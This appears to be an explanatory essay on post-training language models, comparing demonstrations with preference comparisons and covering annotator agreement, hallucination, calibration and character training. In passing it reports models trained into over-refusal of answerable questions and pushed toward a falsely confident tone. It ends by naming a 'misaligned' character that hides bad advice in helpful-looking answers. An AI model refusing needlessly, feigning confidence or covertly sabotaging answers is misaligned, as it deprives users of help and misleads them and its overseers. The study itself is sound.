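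According to the report, even proficient annotators write unevenly, SFT teaches a model their worst answers along with their best, and the most skilled annotators' writing limits how good the model can get. The report argues that people can judge answers better than any they could write, much as they can appreciate art they couldn't make.

These are a team's reflections on its own project, and it didn't run a controlled test in which the same people both wrote and judged answers. Uneven writing is also a reason to buy better demonstrations. When the team replaced millions of examples from public datasets with several thousand good ones, its results improved notably.

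### When the demonstrations come from novelists

If the writers' skill limits what SFT can teach, better writers should raise the limit. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) came close to testing this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

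The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe each one's content, and ran SFT with the description as the prompt and the excerpt as the answer. They left the passages that the human writers had been asked to recreate out of the training data. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared AI passages with human ones without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

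| Readers and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper gives the fine-tuned percentages directly, and the prompted ones can be calculated from its odds ratios. The ratios look more dramatic than the percentages, such as 8.16 for the experts' verdict on fine-tuned style, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

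SFT on books therefore taught GPT-4o something that a description and 20 examples in the prompt had not. Few things developers try to train are harder to state as a rule than an author's voice, yet GPT-4o learned it from demonstrations well enough to reverse the experts' preference. This is strong evidence that behaviours of this kind don't need comparisons.

This result doesn't show that SFT beats preference training, because Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train any model on comparisons for this task. GPT-4o had also already been through preference training, and training on the books may have worked partly by removing habits it had picked up there. The two columns also differ in their models and authors. Still, the result suggests that the Llama 2 team's limit depends on who writes the demonstrations, and that it is much lower for a contractor who has already answered dozens of prompts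 that day than for a Nobel laureate.

### How often judges agree

Two people who choose between answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate can flatter them. Researchers often report kappa instead, which is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If each answer wins half the time, 77% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.54. *Llama 2* uses Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports raw agreement on 300 samples for both people and language models acting as judges.

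| Judges and task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with researchers, on summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with one another | 73% |
| *TaP*: people with one another | Nearly 80% |
| *TaP*: models with one another | Over 90% |
| *Llama 2*: people rating helpfulness | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| *Llama 2*: people rating safety | AC2 of 0.92 on average |
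| Chakrabarty and colleagues: experts on writing quality | Kappa of 0.41 (prompted AI), 0.67 (fine-tuned) |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: general readers on writing quality | Kappa of 0.08 (prompted AI), 0.12 (fine-tuned) |

The rates in different rows aren't directly comparable, but they show that agreement depends heavily on the task and the judges. Safety raters had a scale with a written definition for each score. They also had easier cases, since agreement was highest for models that rarely broke the rules. On helpfulness, people agreed less when the two models were about equally good. The Llama 2 team's reward model was also less accurate on close pairs. It matched 81% of labels that the annotator had marked "significantly better", but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Much of a large preference dataset may therefore be near-ties from which a model can learn very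 little.

Training the labellers helps. Because labellers in the earlier summarisation project had approved copied sentences, Stiennon and colleagues gave their own labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which was 73% of the time. That rate suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from the task and that better instructions wouldn't remove it.

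Readers can share a preference even when kappa is low. General readers had a kappa of 0.12 for the quality of fine-tuned passages, yet they chose the AI passage 70% of the time. Suppose every reader had a 70% chance of choosing it in every pair. Two readers would then agree 58% of the time, but kappa would be zero because that is the rate expected by chance. Labels like these can still teach a model which kind of passage people prefer overall, though they provide little information about which passages are unusually good.

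Agreement also doesn't show that judges want what the developer wants. Experts mostly preferred the human writers' prose to the prompted AI's, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. A developer who hired general readers would train the model towards prose that experts reject, and hiring more of them would only make that direction more certain. The models' high agreement in *TaP* could likewise reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

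### Verdicts that are right one at a time

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that judges can steer a model wrongly even if they never disagree or make mistakes. The paper treats training as an election. The candidates are the strategies a model learned in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking its work as it goes. The voters are the prompts, and each one ranks the strategies by how well they answer it.

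Suppose there are three maths problems and three strategies, and each answer's quality is rated from 0 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern of the paper's example.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use a special trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Checking gets every problem right but loses a little for being long-winded. It has the highest total score but doesn't come first on any problem. Earlier research had shown that standard RLHF works like a voting rule called the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Answering directly gets 4 points, checking gets 3 and the trick gets 2. Training would therefore favour answering directly, which fails completely on the third problem. A comparison records that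 the direct answer to problem 1 was better, but not that the margin was only 0.1.

The example depends on the model being unable to tell the three problems apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. If it could identify the problem that needed care, it could check that one and answer the others directly. Real models can tell many prompts apart, but not perfectly. Zhao and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains whenever there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal ways of sorting prompts. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from perfect comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best one available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result doesn't show how often developers have such goals.

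Disagreement between labellers can help, because split verdicts show how much better one answer is than another, which unanimous verdicts don't. If labellers split on close calls as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, checking would beat the direct answer 47.5% of the time on each of the first two problems and 71% on the third. The average is 55%, so checking would win overall. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because nobody can verify that real disagreement follows the formula. They also prove that the problem returns under a different version of the formula, in which each answer's chance of winning is proportional to its quality.

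They then looked for the effect in reasoning. When a model backtracks, it stops partway through a solution, reconsiders a step and tries again. Backtracking is often unnecessary, but a model can't always predict when it will be needed. For each of 50 questions, the researchers took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human annotator would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, with both detailed and minimal instructions.

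The theory is more convincing than this experiment, which used Gemini in place of human annotators and didn't train a model on Gemini's judgments. Preferring the shorter answer was also reasonable, since both were correct. Training on many such pairs would be harmful if the data included too few pairs in which backtracking had corrected the answer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several remedies. Labellers could call a tie unless one answer is much better, which suits tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails. The developer could also add a few numerical scores. Voting theory shows that a number of scores roughly equal to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor. Or the developer could tell labellers to reward backtracking, but this works only for a behaviour the developer can already name, which removes much of the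 reason for using comparisons.

### Something to choose from

Labellers can choose only among answers that a person or model has produced. Suppose a model gives the wanted kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer samples two answers to each of 10,000 prompts. About 20 of the pairs will contain an answer of that kind. If the rate is one in a million, the expected number is 0.02, so the labellers will almost certainly make all 10,000 comparisons without seeing one.

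Demonstrations don't have this problem, because SFT can use them however unlikely the model was to write them. Once SFT has made the behaviour reasonably common, comparisons can refine it. A developer can also build a preference pair around a chosen answer the model didn't write, but a person or another model has to write that answer, so the pair contains a demonstration.

A model can also lose a behaviour during training. The Llama 2 team trained the third version of its chat model on the highest-scoring answers sampled from the second version alone, and the new model was worse at writing rhyming verse. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions. It says this largely fixed such losses, but gives no figures.

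Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, found the same difficulty when teaching a model one person's style. One of the researchers wrote four demonstration emails and labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. DPO on those pairs never got the model close to the desired style, because none of the sampled answers resembled it. Comparisons worked better when the researchers first ran SFT on the demonstrations and then sampled new pairs, but it still took more than 500 comparisons to match the results of their own method, DITTO, which used only the four demonstrations.

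DITTO gets its results by turning demonstrations into comparisons:

1. Run a little SFT on the demonstrations.
2. Sample several answers from the model to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstration above all of those answers, and rank answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones.
4. Run DPO on pairs drawn from this ranking, then sample again from the updated model and repeat.

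About 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with an answer from the current model, 20% compare a demonstration with an answer from an earlier version, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. The person who wrote the demonstrations doesn't judge any of the pairs. The method assumes that, by that person's own standard, their demonstrations are on average at least as good as anything the model would write.

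In a study with 16 participants, each supplied four emails, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then judged new ones. DITTO's emails won 72% of their comparisons with the other methods, while emails from SFT on the same demonstrations won 60%. GPT-4 won 48% when given the demonstrations in its prompt and 44% when the participants wrote and revised their own instructions. Many people seem better at showing how they write emails than at explaining it. Writing an example of one's own style is fairly easy, and the premise that people judge better than they write doesn't hold there.

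DITTO's lead over SFT also shows that what to ask people for and which loss to use are separate choices, though developers often treat them as one. The participants gave only demonstrations, but the model learned more from them with a comparison loss than with SFT.

SPIN, an earlier method, also ranks demonstrations above the model's own answers, but it did worse than plain SFT in Shaikh and colleagues' tests on 20 authors with seven demonstrations each. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same average update as SFT. When training lowers the probability of the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them, the changes cancel out on average. DPO weights pairs unevenly, so the changes don't cancel.

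DITTO seems to depend heavily on sampling new answers during training and keeping the same reference model throughout. Its average win rate in one set of tests was 70%. This fell to 57% when the researchers sampled all the model's answers at the start, and to 46% when they replaced the reference model after each round, as SPIN does. GPT-4 judged these tests, and it tends to favour text that sounds like a language model's.

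### What a verdict costs and what it teaches

Few published sources give a price for a single comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks, but doesn't give the number of comparisons included. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the same 28 writers to write and to judge, at $75 for a passage of up to 450 words, $75 for ten judgements of quality and $100 for ten of style. Each judgement included a two- or three-sentence explanation. At those rates, one passage costs as much as seven to ten comparisons.

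A label that says only which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information. If labellers match the researchers' verdicts 77% of the time, as in the summary experiment, and either answer is equally likely to be better, each label carries about 0.22 bits about the researchers' verdict. Also asking labellers to rate the strength of their preference on a four-level scale raises the maximum to three bits.

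A 450-word passage has perhaps 600 tokens. If a model typically gives each token a probability of one in four, the passage carries 1,200 bits that the model didn't already have, while ten preference labels carry at most ten bits. This overstates the advantage of the passage, because most of its information is about the particular scene, such as who is in the kitchen, what they are cooking and whether it is raining. A developer who wants to teach style or warmth needs only a small part of that information, whereas all of a label's information is about which answer is better.

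Shaikh and colleagues describe demonstrations as an order of magnitude more efficient than comparisons for individual users. Their figures from the email experiment, four demonstrations against more than 500 comparisons, suggest a factor of over 100. Even if writing one demonstration took as much effort as judging ten comparisons, the demonstrations would take much less effort overall. But the experiment covered one person, one model and one kind of task, and the researchers call it preliminary. It also favours demonstrations because the goal was to match how that person writes, whereas a developer who wants answers that thousands of users will like has no single writer to imitate.

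Demonstrations can also be cheaper when they already exist. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, not counting the price of the books or any later editing. Demonstrations also stay useful longer, whereas the Llama 2 team had to collect new comparisons every week to keep its reward model accurate.

On the other hand, comparisons make better use of a model that already writes well, because a person only has to choose between answers that would have taken hours to write. This favours comparisons for ordinary requests, where the model can produce many good answers, but a person has to write the examples for a style the model has never produced.

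Developers can also combine judging with writing. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose the better of two answers, rated how strongly they preferred it, and then improved it by editing it or telling the model what to change. The improved answer can serve as a demonstration, or as the preferred answer in a new pair with the original as the rejected one. Annotators don't have to write an answer from scratch, and their edits show what was wrong with the original.

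Written criticism also gives more information than a label. A comment such as "you left out why she resigned" identifies the fault directly, whereas isolating it through comparisons would take many pairs. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used only 100 written comments on model summaries. The model rewrote its summaries in response, and the researchers ran SFT on the best rewrites. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 44% after SFT on the original summaries without the comments.

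### When checking is simpler than writing

Judging may be easier than writing for a neural network to learn, even if it isn't easier for people. Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why RLHF often works better than DPO in practice. They prove that the two methods lead to the same model under idealised conditions. The reward model in RLHF can't contain any information about human preferences that wasn't in the pairs it was trained on, and sampling new answers doesn't add any.

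To find out why, they trained small open models on the Reddit summaries. One version learned from the original pairs with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 new summaries for each post, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Both versions used the same human labels, optimiser and number of training steps, but the second version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the researchers varied the amount of data.

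Swamy and colleagues argue that a model that judges answers well can be much simpler than one that writes them well. Recognising that a summary leaves out the main point is easier than writing one that includes it and reads well. A network can therefore learn to judge from fewer examples. Training against the resulting reward model then limits the search to language models that score well under a simple reward model, whereas DPO on the original pairs has to search among all possible language models. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size.

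On this account, there should be no gain in three situations. The first is when the answer is so short that writing it is no harder than checking it. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second is when the checker has to be as complicated as the writer. They tested this with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. To check a summary by that standard, a network would have to be able to produce the reference, so it could write that out instead. The reward model brought no improvement in this test. The third is when data is unlimited, since with enough comparisons a network could learn the writer directly. This is harder to test, but the steady gap on ordinary summaries suggests that the available data fell far short of that point.

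The researchers tested several rival explanations and found problems with each, but they say they can't rule them all out. Both methods they compared use comparisons, so their results don't show that comparisons beat demonstrations. They expect a similar argument to apply to demonstrations, from which a network can also learn to check answers before it learns to write them. If so, the advantage of simple checking doesn't depend on people judging answers. DITTO is a partial example, because its participants supplied four emails each and the training procedure made the comparisons.

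## Behaviours that depend on what the model knows

Better writers can help a developer who wants warmer emails or better prose, but not when the right answer depends on what the model knows. For example, a user might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. A model that learned the answer in pretraining should reply "Solo", but one that didn't should say it doesn't know, so no single demonstration suits both.

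### How a true answer can teach a model to invent

The film example comes from an April 2023 talk on truthfulness by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, a demonstration answering that *Star Wars* is science fiction teaches a model to report what it knows, because pretraining has already covered that fact. If the model has never come across the Han Solo film, a demonstration with the answer "Solo" teaches it to make things up, even though the answer is true.

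Goldberg, whose essay retells Schulman's argument, says the model may memorise "Solo", which does no harm but little good, since developers want it to answer questions that aren't in the training data. Or it may generalise, and learn to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. The opposite mistake can arise when developers train one model on another's answers. If the first model replied "I don't know" to a question the second could have answered, the second learns to say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer. Whoever writes the demonstrations can't avoid either mistake, because they don't know what the trained model knows.

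Goldberg's remedy is reinforcement learning (RL), by which he means any training that uses scores for the model's own answers. Film titles the model invents will sometimes be right, but most will score badly, while answers from memory will score well. Over many questions, the model can learn to answer from memory and otherwise abstain. The scorer only has to check whether each answer is right, without finding out what the model knows.

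Schulman suggested still using demonstrations to teach the model phrases that express doubt or challenge a false premise, then using RL to teach it when to use them. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summaries, which draw on text in the prompt, or to stories, which don't need to be true.

### What the argument assumes

Goldberg writes that his other arguments for RL may or may not hold in practice, but this one "provably holds". Models with different knowledge need different answers, and that part of the argument requires no evidence. Whether ordinary SFT therefore teaches models to make up answers depends on how they generalise, which only experiments can show.

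Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran such an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a Google model without assistant training. They asked it each factual question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. In some runs they stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In those runs, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes the model had learned them all and had become worse at answering other questions.

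In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy only on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the original model reliably got right. It answered 95.6% of them correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained for 50 passes on well-known facts scored 98.4%. The harm also spread between subjects. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded something. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from later research: after a model learns new facts, the words in their answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

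This supports Schulman's account of how invention spreads, but it doesn't show that demonstrations must cause invention. The harm appeared mainly after long training, in one model that gave short factual answers. A developer can avoid much of it by stopping training early or leaving out facts the model doesn't know.

A model can also know a fact only partly, which Goldberg's two cases don't cover. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, PaLM sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes the wrong one, Belmopan. Training only on facts the model sometimes got right gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it always got right.

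The argument for RL also requires a scorer that can recognise made-up answers. A labeller who has never heard of the film may approve any plausible title. Schulman acknowledged that labellers often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Reward models make factual errors too, and according to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), these can seriously undermine RL meant to make biographies and plot summaries more accurate.

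Goldberg proposes using human-written answers to check the model's own answers. A second model, trained by SFT to compare texts, would judge whether the two agree. "Solo" could then do no harm, because the first model never has to copy it.

Like Goldberg's argument for negative feedback, this one lends little support to training on a fixed set of preference pairs. If one pair prefers "Solo" to "Rogue One", DPO will make "Solo" more likely relative to "Rogue One" whether or not the model knows the film, just as SFT would. Gekhman and colleagues note that their findings may extend to DPO on fixed data, but they didn't test this.

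### Asking the model first

Developers can often find out what a model knows by asking it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model every training question and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then used ordinary SFT to train it on demonstrations that gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

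The researchers measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is best. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.87 with R-Tuning and 51.93 with SFT on the answers alone. The gain was much smaller on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where the same model scored 94.44 and 94.00. On ParaRel subjects left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning (74.61) than without it (78.08).

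A variant of R-Tuning identifies uncertain questions without using the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked better than the original method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning as a comparison method because of its broad adoption.

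Probing therefore removes the strongest objection to demonstrations, but preference training might still make better use of the same information. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For SFT, they paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a fixed refusal sentence.

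DPO needed an extra step because the original model almost never expressed ignorance, so there were almost no refusals to reward. Goldberg had foreseen this and suggested starting with SFT, which Cheng and colleagues did with half of the data. They then sampled the fine-tuned model's answers to the other half and built preference pairs from them, choosing a correct answer over the refusal for known questions and the refusal over a wrong answer for unknown ones.

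The table gives percentages of all test questions. The "truthful" total is the sum of correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries that the researchers kept out of training. The last row is calculated from the share of unknown questions in each test.

| Model | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Right refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful, TriviaQA | Truthful, Natural Questions |
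|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to admit ignorance in the prompt | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

DPO did better than SFT on TriviaQA because SFT had made the model refuse too many questions, including 43% of those it could answer. SFT did better on Natural Questions, where the model could answer fewer of the questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training making the model more likely to answer.

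These totals can mislead because they treat a needless refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. A model that refused everything (last row) would beat all the trained models on Natural Questions, but it would be useless. The DPO model answered 16% of the TriviaQA questions when it should have refused by the researchers' standard, compared with 9% for the SFT model. There is stronger evidence that DPO changes how readily the model answers than that it gives the model a better sense of what it knows.

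Cheng and colleagues also tested Goldberg's warning about borrowed answers. When they trained Llama on labels made by probing a different model, Baichuan2-7B-chat, Llama refused to answer 81% of the questions it knew the answers to. Baichuan's labels contained more refusals than Llama's own, which probably explains part of the increase in refusals.

### What a wrong answer should cost

How often a model should abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

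$$p - k(1-p).$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold is 50%. If it loses nothing, any guess is at least as good as not answering.

Gekhman and colleagues' last experiment shows how much the penalty matters. They trained PaLM on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then trained another copy with "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers. The first model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The second answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right, which makes 36.3% of the whole test. Applying the scoring rule to 100 questions gives these totals:

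| Model | No penalty | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the answers | 43 | −14 | −128 |
| Trained to abstain on unknown facts | 36 | 14 | −31 |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model scores best under one of the three penalties. The second model does badly at $k = 3$ because Gekhman and colleagues called a fact unknown only if all 170 attempts failed, so they trained the model to answer even when it was probably wrong. Cheng and colleagues called a fact known only if all ten attempts were correct. A developer who writes demonstrations based on tests of what a model knows also chooses a penalty when they choose this cut-off, even if unintentionally.

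In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to explain why models still guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its pretraining data appear only once.

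Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks set $k$ at zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

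They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each test question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the rule above, with $k$ calculated from the threshold. (Their example gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) When the question states the threshold, one model can be best at every setting, because it can answer more freely when the penalty is small. Otherwise, which of a cautious model and a bold one scores better depends on the penalty. Developers can use the same rule in training by varying the threshold from prompt to prompt and scoring the answers accordingly.

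Preference labels leave out the penalty, because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Schulman made a similar complaint about OpenAI's reward model.

Developers can put the penalty back by weighting the pairs. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and suppose its answers to them are right with probability $p$. If each answer goes into a pair with "I don't know", a share $p$ of the pairs will favour answering and $1-p$ will favour abstaining. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives answering a lead of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. Unweighted pairs therefore have the same threshold as a penalty of 1. Counting each pair that favours abstaining $k$ times changes the lead to

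$$\log\frac{p}{k(1-p)},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > k/(1+k)$.

### Saying how sure

A model can also answer and state how likely it is to be right, which lets the user decide what to do. Ordinary preference training may discourage this. Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT and now sells a rival training method, argues that a reward model can easily recognise expressions of doubt and penalise them, so the assistant learns to sound confident. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a write-up of his talk, points out that InstructGPT invented facts less often than the original GPT-3. Preference training can therefore make a model invent fewer facts while still favouring a confident tone, much as it can favour flattery.

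A method called RLCR trains stated confidence with a numerical reward. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes how it adds a Brier score, a standard measure of the gap between stated confidence and the outcome, to the usual reward for a correct answer. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $c - (q-c)^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

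$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating it gives the highest average reward. With a 60% chance of being right, a model gets 0.36 on average for stating 60% and 0.20 for claiming certainty. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Some other rewards that seem to encourage honesty fail on this last point. Suppose the developer replaced the squared gap with a logarithmic penalty, another standard measure. A model whose best answer had a 20% chance of being right would average −0.30 if it gave that answer and stated 20% confidence. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

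RLCR needs answers that a program can mark, and it expresses confidence as a number. People more often express confidence through wording, which preference pairs can train if the judge considers how an answer affects a listener. LACIE, a method from 2024, trains expressed confidence according to whether a listener is rightly persuaded. If the right answer is Punta Gorda, a listener should in principle accept "It's definitely Punta Gorda" and reject "It's definitely Belmopan". The firm wording is better when the model's answer is right, and "It might be Belmopan" is better when the answer is wrong. If the model answers similar questions correctly 80% of the time, 80% of such pairs will favour the firm wording.

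The judge has to know both the correct answer and the listener's reaction. Otherwise, the pairs would train the model to persuade people whether or not it was right.

### Asking what the user meant

A model may know everything about a subject and still not know what the user means. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error, because the prompt and answer alone don't show that anything went wrong, but they note that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for asking what the user meant.

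A labeller comparing two replies faces the same difficulty, because the answer about mobiles looks complete while "Do you mean a mobile or a landline?" contains no information about phones. Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed in 2024 that the labeller should consider the turns that follow the clarifying question.

Suppose 60% of the people who send this prompt mean mobiles and the rest mean landlines. Answering about mobiles straight away satisfies 60% of them. Asking first could satisfy everyone, but it adds a turn. If a satisfied user is worth 1 point, asking is better when the penalty for the extra turn is less than 0.4 points. If 95% of users mean mobiles, the penalty must be less than 0.05 points. A judge who sees the later turns can therefore also penalise needless questions, which matters because a model that has learned to ask may ask too often.

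Judging this way takes more work, since somebody has to play each kind of user and then compare the final answers. When both answers are short, the model can avoid the problem by giving both at once.

Demonstrations are better suited to teaching clarifying questions than to teaching "I don't know". An ambiguous prompt is ambiguous for every model, so the person writing a demonstration can choose a sensible question without knowing what the model knows. But the prompt doesn't show how often users intend each meaning, which determines whether the question is worth asking.

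## Character, tone and humour

Character training shapes the manner of a model's answers more than their content. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks where to buy steroids. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, replies that it can't help. Versions of the same model with different characters also decline, but a sarcastic one supposes that the user wants to become "the next Arnold Schwarzenegger or something", while a caring one gently suggests healthier approaches.

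Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that style is bound up with the information itself, contrary to critics who used to dismiss this side of preference training as "just style". He adds that people credit Llama 3's very high scores on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, to its "more fun personality". It was more succinct and clever than other models of its time. Manner is also hard to separate from content in practice, since a frank model and a tactful one will tell a user different things about a bad business plan.

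### Claude ranks its own answers

The best-known account of character training is Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024). The company wanted its Claude 3 models to show traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and it wrote a list of traits in the first person. One begins "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Others describe the model itself. For example, Claude should want a warm relationship with users, but also want them to understand that it can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them.

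The training then goes as follows:

1. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude.
2. Claude reads the traits and writes several answers to each message.
3. Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings, and uses it to teach Claude the traits.

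Researchers write the traits and closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour, but no person compares answers. Anthropic calls the procedure a variant of Constitutional AI, its method of training a model on judgements the model makes from written principles.

The traits are already described in words, so the comparisons aren't needed to define them, but they may help show how strongly each trait should be expressed. A statement about curiosity doesn't specify how many questions a model should ask someone who only wants a recipe. A judge comparing several attempts can pick the one that gets the balance right. This would suit Anthropic's stated aim of nudging Claude's general behaviour without giving it rules from which it never deviates.

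Anthropic also chose traits meant to make Claude honest about its own leanings and curious about other people's. It decided against having Claude adopt each user's views, which would be pandering, or hold moderate views, which are still one particular outlook. It also decided against having Claude claim to have no opinions, which would mislead people because training gives a model some anyway.

The company published no measurements with this account. It says many people found Claude 3 more engaging and thinks character training may be part of the reason. It adds, however, that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait.

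In January 2026 Anthropic released an updated constitution for Claude, which staff had previously called the "soul" doc. Amanda Askell, who is in charge of shaping Claude's character, discussed it in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to write many kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant. Anthropic's character training therefore now involves more than the ranking procedure of 2024.

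### Eleven characters and three models

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full details of its method, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They applied it to three small models already trained as assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B), giving each model eleven characters in turn. Most are ways of speaking, such as sarcastic, humorous, poetic or nonchalant. Three are more about values: "loving", "flourishing" (candid, and concerned above all with the good of humanity) and "misaligned" (a saboteur that hides bad advice in helpful-looking answers).

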